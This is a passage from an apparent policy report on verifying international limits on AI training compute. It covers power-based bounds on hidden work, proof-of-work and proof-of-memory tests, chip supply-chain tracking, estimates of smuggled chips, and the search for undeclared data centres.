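The division also assumes that inspectors know how much power a working chip draws. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia's A100 and found that its power draw varies a good deal. They studied how much hidden work a party could run on a declared chip without using a suspicious amount of energy, assuming that the verifier has a perfect meter, knows how much declared work ran and has confirmed its number format.

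A transistor uses energy when it switches, so the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. Zeros use less energy because they cause little switching. On the A100, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The chip's idle power was also uncertain, by 41 watts.

In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's rated 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The hidden work can then be calculated as follows:

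- The verifier has to accept the energy use of the most expensive version of the declared work, while the party runs the cheapest. The difference is about 143 watts.
- The uncertainty about idle power adds 41 watts, for a total of 184.
- Hidden 8-bit work can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, so 184 watts is enough for about 361 trillion operations per second.

This is 1.16 times the chip's rated 16-bit speed. The chip has time for it because it works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Declared work that took up more of the chip would leave less time for hidden work. If it took up less, it would also use less energy, so it could mask less of the energy used by hidden work.

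The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. The hidden operations that use the least power multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing useful, and a party may be unable to combine all three advantages. When Kimpson and colleagues built an actual attack, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The bound falls to 34% if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips to learn how much energy the work uses. It falls to 7.1% if the hidden work also resembles the two language-model calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and to 5.9% if the verifier can assume that the chip was never cold and unused. But re-running the work helps little, and the bound stays near 100%, unless the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage rises and falls with it. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for reading the clock speed that a verifier could deploy today.

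These percentages describe hidden work on declared chips, but a party could also use the electricity it saves on declared chips to run undeclared ones. At a site with 80,000 chips, 5.9% would equal the work of about 4,700 chips. This only indicates the scale, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole site, where the party can choose how to spread the work. They also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. An external meter would include power conversion and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

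### Chips that are idle or switched off

An idle chip uses little power. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, compared with a rated maximum of 400 watts. The 5 spare megawatts in the example could keep at least 52,000 undeclared A100s switched on but idle, not counting the power used by their servers. Chips that are switched off or still in their crates draw no power.

Power therefore limits how much capacity a party can run at one time, while a declaration states how much it holds. Undeclared chips can't train anything while they are off, but the party could move them to a secret site or run them in place of declared chips. Leaving four declared A100s idle frees enough electricity to run three undeclared ones at full power without changing the site's total power use.

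Power measurement works much better when a party claims to have shut a site down. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that inspectors visit huge data centres and check whether they still use a lot of power and cooling. The example site's load should fall from 100 megawatts to a few, and low-energy arithmetic or inflated cooling figures could not account for 80 megawatts.

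### Proof of work

To get a lower bound, a verifier can give the site a calculation that takes a lot of work to do but little to check. This is called proof of work, and it has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a new random number, from which the site generates the problem. The site therefore can't prepare the answer in advance.
2. The site's chips do the calculation and return a short digital fingerprint of the results.
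3. The verifier checks how long this took and whether a random part of the results is correct.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested such problems on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips. In one, the chip tries inputs to a scrambling function until an output falls below a set value. The number of attempts depends on luck, so the solving times vary widely. To estimate a chip's speed with a standard error of 5%, a verifier would have to average the times of about 400 solutions, and for 1% they would need 10,000.

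Another of their problems is to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which uses the same circuits as AI training. Each multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. The verifier can check the product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a few random vectors, which takes roughly two thousand times less work than repeating the multiplication.

The method can scale up to the example site. Suppose the verifier asks for 470 million of these multiplications, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, and the site finishes in ten minutes. It must have averaged 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would take 55,700 H100s running at their full rated speed. Real chips run slower than that. At 70% of the rated speed, the site would need about 80,000 chips, which fits the declaration, but the test strictly shows only that it has at least 55,700.

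With 5,000 undeclared chips as well, the site could finish in about nine minutes and 25 seconds, but the operator has no reason to include them in the calculation. It can leave them switched off or keep them on secret work, and the site will finish in ten minutes as expected. A timed calculation therefore can't rule out additional chips, because the operator decides how much of its hardware takes part.

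Timed computation is better at exposing dummies and large shortages. If 20,000 of the listed chips were missing, the job would take over 13 minutes, but 320 missing chips would add only 2.4 seconds, which the operator could attribute to a busy network. Testing sampled chips individually would be more sensitive to small shortages.

The chips that do the computation also don't have to be at the site. The input is a short random number and the output is a short fingerprint, so an operator could send part of the job to another building over an ordinary internet connection. A party that had diverted 5,000 chips to a secret hall could use them to help the declared site pass. Monfared and colleagues chose problems that other types of hardware solve slowly, but they accept that an identical chip elsewhere could provide the answer. To check capacity, the verifier would have to disconnect the site's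 external links during the test.

### Proof of memory

In a proof of memory, the verifier checks how much fast memory the chips have and whether it is full. The research note on software-based verification describes a procedure for chips that are supposed to be doing nothing:

1. The verifier sends a short random number. The chip uses it to generate data that it can't compress, by a deliberately slow method, and fills 99% of its memory.
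2. The verifier keeps sending new random numbers. Each time, the chip has to combine the number with all of the stored data and return the result.
3. The verifier raises an alarm if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as it should.

A chip that has deleted the data to make room for other work must first regenerate it, which takes far too long. The verifier can recalculate the answers from the same random numbers without a time limit. But the note does not establish whether the scheme works on an H100, and it does not cover systems with several chips. Its author also thinks it fairly likely that the note contains major errors.

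In a similar test, Monfared and colleagues put 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asked questions about it at random times. When they moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a large language model on the same chip also caused a visible delay, because the model and the test data didn't both fit in its memory.

These tests show the difference is large enough to measure, but Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and didn't work out how often the test would raise false alarms or miss a violation. They describe the results as indicators rather than proof. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so their test also left about a quarter free for other uses.

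Fast links between servers in a data centre complicate the test, because one chip can read another's memory over the network. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that a verifier must rule this out, either by precise timing or by unplugging the links. Its author knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most of the earlier experiments in the draft relied on a timing device close to the memory.

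Filling the memory also interrupts normal work. The draft estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the chips and main memory of a group of linked servers, and hours for their disks. All the memory has to be full at the same time because, as the engineering firm Amodo explains in *Memory Wipes*, if inspectors wiped one disk and then the next, an attacker could move data between them. Amodo also found that some memory in a GB200 system can't be wiped, for example because it holds drivers and keys.

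If the test succeeds, the site has at least the declared amount of fast memory, and the declared chips have no room for a hidden job. This is again a lower bound, because a party could run the hidden job on undeclared chips that never take part in the test.

### Leaving no power or time for extra chips

Timed computation can provide evidence about extra chips only if the verifier also accounts for everything those chips would need to run. Several proposals account for computing time. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), devices record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, and the verifier later has a sample of the declared work repeated. If these checks are frequent enough, the verifier can become confident that the cluster had no time or free chips for other work.

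That conclusion holds only for the chips in the account. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), places the problem of undeclared computing resources outside its scope. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a similar calculation, in which verifiers work out how much computing the declared work required and compare it with the estimated capacity of the servers. That capacity is an input to the calculation, so if the party lists 80,000 chips and has 85,000, the verifier can account for every hour of the 80,000 while the other 5,000 train a model.

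Baker and colleagues propose estimating that input with power meters and other sensors instead of relying on the operator's figure. The verifier would then check whether the declared work adds up to the estimated total. They list modelling how much power a given job should take as an unsolved research problem, and expect that parties could circumvent such methods until research advances. The A100 measurements give an idea of how much improvement is still needed.

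A capacity check would work only if every declared chip is busy with a known task, no outside computer helps, and the site physically cannot draw more than a fixed amount of power. Suppose the racks in the example can receive at most 82 megawatts from all sources, and the 80,000 declared chips use 80 megawatts during the test. That leaves at most 2 megawatts for other chips, enough for about 2,000 H100s.

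This upper bound holds only during the test. Afterwards, the operator can let declared chips idle and give their power to undeclared ones. The verifier could keep the declared chips occupied permanently, but Monfared and colleagues found that continuous test problems noticeably slowed language models running on the same chip. Their memory test, run at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on speed but took up most of the memory. It would be better to keep the chips busy with their normal work, provided the verifier can confirm how much computing that work really needs.

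The essay on slowing AI training sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of a developer's computing through proof of work or memory, on the assumption that about 5% might be in secret data centres anyway. Its author knew of no prototype that reached this level, but later added that proof of memory was probably workable and that some of the measures would probably have prototypes within months.

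Even 95% would be too coarse for a strict training limit, because the remaining 5% of the example site is 4,000 chips, more than twelve times the significant number for 10²⁴ operations. None of these conditions would reveal chips that stay switched off, so inspectors still have to search the building for them.

### When the site total and the chip sample disagree

A site total and a random sample of chips have different weaknesses, so inspectors can use each to interpret the other. If 320 of the 80,000 listed H100s are missing, a random sample of 574 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors might find all 574 present and working, yet measure the site using 5 megawatts more than its listed chips and cooling should need. Both results can be correct, because a sample drawn from the list can't include unlisted chips.

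The five-megawatt surplus could be powering 5,000 H100s, which fill about 156 racks with four eight-chip servers each, or about 36 GB200 racks. Meters on each hall and then on each row of racks would narrow down where the power goes. If the 5,000 chips were in ordinary server rooms, 38 random floor-to-list checks would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If these checks found nothing, the remaining explanations would be inefficient cooling, other equipment or a hidden room, and inspectors could follow the cables to find out which.

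Now suppose the site draws 4 megawatts less than expected while all its chips are supposedly working on a timed task. Four thousand missing chips could explain the shortfall, but a sample of 574 would then include about 29 of them on average, so finding all 574 present and working practically rules out mass removal. In that case, the verifier's figure for power per chip is probably wrong. Inspectors can correct it by metering some of the sampled racks during the task, as long as they choose the racks at random and the operator can't give them special treatment.

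Power accounting can't reliably detect small shortages. If two of the 574 sampled chips are missing and the operator can't explain where they went, the best estimate is that about 280 are missing from the whole site. These would use about 0.28 megawatts, far less than the likely error in the site's power account. The inspectors should trace the two missing chips even if the electricity bill matches the declaration, because it would match almost as well with all 280 chips in another building.

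## Capacity outside the declaration

Suppose two states each declare 100,000 H100s at ten sites, and both lists are accurate. One state has no other chips, while the other has 50,000 more in a disused factory. Inspectors who sample chips, search the halls and read the meters at the ten sites will get the same results in both states. A larger sample would not help, because inspectors would still draw it only from the declared sites.

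A verifier can put an upper bound on undeclared capacity by subtracting the chips it can account for from the total that manufacturers have made, but this doesn't show where the remaining chips are. It can also search for undeclared data centers, though this misses small sites.

### The balance of production

The subtraction is:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed − chips held by states outside the agreement

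No declarations exist yet, but Koopmanschap and Barten did a rough version of this calculation with data from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for individual owners.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
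| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as "chips", but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, which differ from the number of physical chips. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents, for example, are about 520,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Adding CoreWeave and xAI to these five brings the total to 15.7 million.

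Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That million is a judgement and may be too low. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 companies of its kind in the US and Europe combined. If that holds for chip counts, those 15 together own less than 0.85 million of the 3.36 million in the last row. Tesla reports another 120,000. That leaves about 2.4 million with smaller firms, government-backed projects, laboratories and unidentified owners.

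At 40% utilisation, an unexplained remainder of one million H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Ruling out a prohibited run would require a remainder below 320,000 H100s (1.6% of the world's stock) under the most permissive limit, and below 320 (0.0016%) under the strictest. Probably no single party holds the whole unexplained million, but the balance cannot rule that out.

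The stock has also grown since those figures. Voronoi's *Ranked* implies shipments of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that You reports, the total reached about 33 million by mid-2026. The 2.6-fold annual growth in Li's comparison gives about 31 million. If 5% of the stock were still unexplained, that would now be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028, and 5% of that would be 10 million.

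### Following chips from the factory

A verifier could do much better by recording each chip as it is made. This is feasible because very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. It prints their circuits on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Workers then cut each wafer into pieces called dies and join the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This last step, called advanced packaging, is also dominated by TSMC. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

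Shavit proposes a chain of custody that would work as follows:

1. Monitors count the wafers at every advanced factory, for example with continuous video of the key machines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer.
2. Wafers and dies travel under secure, verifiable transport to the plants that cut, test and package them. There are more of these plants than advanced factories, so this stage needs particular care.
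3. If anything goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
4. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, its unique number goes into a directory of owners, which the owner must update after a resale or loss.

Inspectors can test the directory with the same random samples they use for declarations. If a party reports many chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the verifier investigate. Shavit would exempt chips bought by individuals as long as they remain a small share of the total, but even a small share could matter if the training limit is low.

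Chip counts are least reliable early in production, because many dies don't work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 70% of the 600,000 dies work. If the factory reports that only 69% work, it can leave 6,000 working dies undeclared, almost 19 times the 320 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Monitors would therefore have to watch the factory test dies and destroy the rejects.

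Memory suppliers' accounts can be used as a cross-check. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 6,000 hidden chips would need 30,000 stacks. Anyone hiding the chips would also have to falsify the memory accounts or divert stacks listed for another product.

Koopmanschap and Barten add two rules to chip tracking. States would normally refuse transfers of chips and chipmaking equipment outside the system and would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. They consider these measures technically sufficient today because, in the worst case, the parties could halt all production. But their analysis leaves out commercial and legal obstacles. Governments would be very reluctant to stop the world's supply of AI chips over a few thousand missing dies.

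If tracking works, no new chips can reach hidden sites, and the verifier only has to find hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips could remain useful for years. Their share of the world's capacity would shrink, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement might have to lower its training limit over the same period.

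### Errors in each term

Without a chain of custody, every term in the balance is an estimate. Epoch AI infers the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and the prices of different models. It is least confident about Amazon's own chips, for which it relies largely on indirect evidence.

Timing adds another error. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the servers may not start work until weeks or months later. At the shipment rate of late 2025, a one-month delay would leave about 1.5 million H100-equivalents sold but not yet running, which is more than the supposed unexplained million. If shipments kept growing at the same rate, that figure would be about 3 million by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's chips alone at 2 million H100-equivalents.

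Chip holdings are uncertain even for a company that publishes a lot about itself. CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity for each quarter of 2025 but not its number of chips, so Epoch AI divided the added power by the estimated power needs of each chip model. It then allowed for 79,000 chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. The 90% interval for CoreWeave's total runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. This is unusually precise for an outside estimate, but the interval is still 172 times as wide as the significant number for a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

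Scrapped chips are another gap. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, operators with 20 million chips would replace about 90,000 of them each year. Outside researchers mostly have to guess what happened to old hardware. Epoch AI, for example, assumed that CoreWeave had retired half of its 2022 chips during 2023.

The capacity figure for states outside the agreement depends on where chips are, but Epoch AI's data record who owns them. An American company may build a data centre in Malaysia or rent capacity there to a Chinese customer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's chips. Customs records help locate the rest. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

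With a complete register, the verifier could replace most of these estimates by comparing the serial numbers that factories issued with those that owners declared. This would identify the missing chips and the last known holder of each. Secret production and false entries would remain problems, but uncertainty about prices and product mixes would no longer matter.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling despite US export controls shows how many chips can leave the recorded supply chain even when a powerful government tries to prevent it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

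Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales inside China. For exports, it compiled indictments and press investigations, whose allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. For sales inside China, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by what each might sell in a year, and got 700,000.

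These two results are fairly close, but both rest on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases make up about a quarter of all diverted capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It chose this range partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Evidence from dealers is no firmer. The US think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

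A production balance can also be drawn up for a single owner, as in the alleged case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment at its sites equivalent to only about 86,000, a gap of about 50,000. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Still, anyone with reliable import records and a count of the chips at the owner's sites could find such a gap without knowing where the chips had gone.

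Customs offices can compare records in a similar way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 107,000 H100s. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs offices may value the same goods differently or disagree about where the goods came from.

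Most smuggled chips are probably in the "everyone else" row of the earlier table. Epoch AI assumes that the largest American buyers did not resell their chips, and that most smuggling went through server manufacturers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. On the central estimate, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of that row.

An agreement that included China would need the present owners of smuggled chips to declare them. Reselling the chips is legal in China, but US prosecutors could use declared serial numbers to trace the suppliers. Owners would therefore have a reason to leave smuggled chips off the list even if they did not intend to break a training limit. The US might have to promise not to use declarations as evidence in export cases.

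### Chips made in China

China's own production makes the balance harder to calculate, because monitors at TSMC would not see all of it. Of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies acquired officially, Epoch AI attributes about 400,000 to Nvidia. The remaining 700,000 or so came from other makers, including Huawei. Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the total for the companies it lists.

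SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei's chip production in 2024 and 2025 depended on a "die bank", a stock of dies from TSMC. A verifier who counted only finished chips would have missed these dies while they were in storage. The initial declaration would therefore have to include wafers, dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips.

SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to take over. It estimated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity of at least 45,000. A verifier without access to SMIC could not easily tell whether the company had used another thousand wafers, enough for tens of thousands of dies, for AI chips or phone processors. Supplies of high-bandwidth memory might give a better limit on the number of AI chips, provided China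 has no large unrecorded stock or production of its own.

Secret chip factories are a less immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex. A covert plant would become more plausible if a lower training limit made simpler chips dangerous. Even then, they expect it to be easier to find than the small data centres its chips could fill.

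### Searching for hidden sites

The search for data centres depends mainly on heat. A site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is unusual for such a small building. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

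The table gives their assessment for sites that nobody has tried to hide. The last column shows what each site could do at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Chance of finding it | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | High | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers at a small building | Fairly high | 3 × 10²⁵ |
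| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Much lower | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low | 3 × 10²³ |

A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days while looking like an ordinary commercial building. Some proposals would require licenses for clusters of this size or smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one proposal sets the threshold at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers. An unlicensed cluster just above that threshold would fit in a container or two. A search works much better for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, since a party would need more than 300 megawatts to exceed it in 90 days.

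Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock. Above 100 kilowatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres and far more businesses with a similar load.

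Much of the evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which Koopmanschap and Barten use to assess satellite surveillance. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A method that found half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The result suggests that small sites are difficult to recognise, but it doesn't show where detection becomes impossible.

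A classifier that recognised 20 out of 20 large sites could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). False alarms also matter, because a search covers far more ordinary buildings than data centres. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other evidence.

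They acknowledge that their boundary of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with methods they don't publish.

### When a party tries to hide a site

The assessment is much less favourable when a party tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also say concealment has been little studied, so this range is very uncertain.

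A party could, for example, put 10,000 chips in a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power connection. It could generate its own electricity, which would keep the site out of the utility's records. Intercepting network traffic would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration from fans and compressors can help find underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, and dampers weaken the signal.

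Combining search methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites miss an undeclared site half the time and power records miss it 40% of the time. If these failures are independent, both methods miss it 20% of the time. But putting the site in a factory with its own generators would defeat both methods, so multiplying the two figures would understate the chance of missing the site.

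The balance of production and the search can also support each other. If a party had a million unexplained H100s, putting them all at one site would take about a gigawatt of power. It could spread them over 1,000 small sites, but each would need staff, repairs and deliveries. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure per year, at least one would almost certainly be exposed within a year. A party with only one site of 1,000 chips would have a 99% chance of keeping it secret for a year, and would need to keep it secret for only a month.

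### Tips and inspections outside declared sites

Iraq shows how the IAEA's early focus on declared facilities could fail. At the Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors regularly verified reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme elsewhere in the complex. The extent of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

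North Korea's declaration failed for a different reason. In 1992, IAEA laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. US satellite images then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to contain the resulting waste. The IAEA requested a special inspection of both in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could find evidence of undeclared work in the material North Korea had declared, but chips at a declared site carry no comparable trace of training done on other chips.

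The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to these failures. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and collect dust to test for nuclear material. A similar rule for compute could require parties to report chipmaking equipment, large cooling plants and new power connections even where they declare no chips.

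Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to look, and they have often learned this from outside sources. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies had found another, at Fordow, before Iran reported it to the IAEA in 2009. The people most likely to know about an undeclared data centre include builders, electricians, chip dealers and researchers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers, but two contain no measures for finding hidden capacity.

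A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a suspicious place. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no state has requested one. Under its rules, the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Staff who could move 40 servers overnight could remove many more in that time, and a container with 100 H100s could leave on a lorry within hours.

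As at declared sites, inspectors would have to watch the exits, and satellites could follow any vehicles that had already left. A party would find it harder to remove the cooling plant and power supply of a 10-megawatt site in four days than to remove the chips. Finding that equipment would not prove that AI chips had been there, but the party would have to explain what had needed so much power.

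## What verified capacity shows about training

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a party has exactly the 100,000 H100s it declared. This limits what the party can train with them. At their full rated speed, the chips can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations in a year, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ at 40% utilisation.

Below that ceiling, inspectors can't tell from the figure what the party did. Switching the chips from serving users or simulating the climate to training a model takes new software but no new hardware, so inspectors who return will find every chip in its listed place. Even 1% of the cluster's computing time over 90 days is enough for 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

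Counting was more useful for missiles because START I limited their number. Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges instead. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different configuration, material for a bomb. Counting centrifuges shows how much uranium a state could enrich, but not how highly the state enriched it.

### How low a cap would have to be

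One argument for checking capacity alone is that if a party has too few chips for a prohibited run, inspectors don't need to know what it does with them or look at its software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies this reasoning to individual sites, and suggests excluding data centres from further monitoring if they have too few AI chips for a large run.

The argument is sound if the cap is low enough. The lowest training limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10²⁴ operations, from Scher and colleagues. The next lowest are 10²⁵, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷, from both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. The table shows roughly how many H100s a party could hold without being able to reach each limit within a year at 40% utilisation. The last column shows how long xAI would need to reach each limit with the 550,000 H100-equivalents it had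 at the end of 2025.

| Training limit (operations) | Largest safe stock of H100s | Share of the world's 20.2 million | Time xAI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.0004% | 76 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.004% | 13 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 0.04% | 5 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 0.4% | 53 days |

Even under the most permissive limit, xAI would have to give up about six out of seven of its chips. If the parties were states, US companies together could keep only 79,000 H100s. Allowing for two-year training runs would halve these limits. A cap could therefore replace checks on use only if the parties were willing to dismantle or switch off nearly all their AI chips.

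Two of the proposals combine a training limit with a limit on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, the speed of about 10,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. At that limit, 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years running continuously. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in 116 days at full speed, or 289 days at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing.

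Under the lower limit, how a party uses its compute is irrelevant only if the limit covers all the compute it owns. If the limit applied to each cluster separately, a party could build ten clusters of the permitted size and train one model on all of them.

### Fewer operations for the same model

A limit on the number of training operations only approximates a limit on what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

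Suppose negotiators choose a limit of 10²⁶ operations because they consider smaller training runs safe. The next table shows how much of that safety margin would remain after two years at different rates of progress. The chip numbers assume a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. The last column gives the approximate number of random checks needed for a 90% chance of finding that many chips missing from a list of 100,000.

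| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations for the same capability after two years | H100s needed | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 29 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 65 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 320 | 717 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 | 22,600 |

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but the rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it has little data and describes the method as quite unreliable.

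*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the faster estimates. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates come from two changes, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of training, so some of the apparent yearly progress may come from bigger computing budgets rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. A party limited to a small secret run might therefore gain less from such advances than the headline rates suggest. Still, if the compute needed for a given result halved every year, the number of chips needed would fall to a quarter in two years.

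Another reason for optimism, according to Shavit, is that the runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which stay large and need few samples to detect. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the computing used for such models has grown about 5-fold a year. The size of these runs helps an agreement that only aims to give notice of the newest models, but one that aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering its compute limit.

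Barnett thinks such an agreement would also have to restrict some AI research if it were to last more than a few months. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work, though a state could refuse access to a classified programme.

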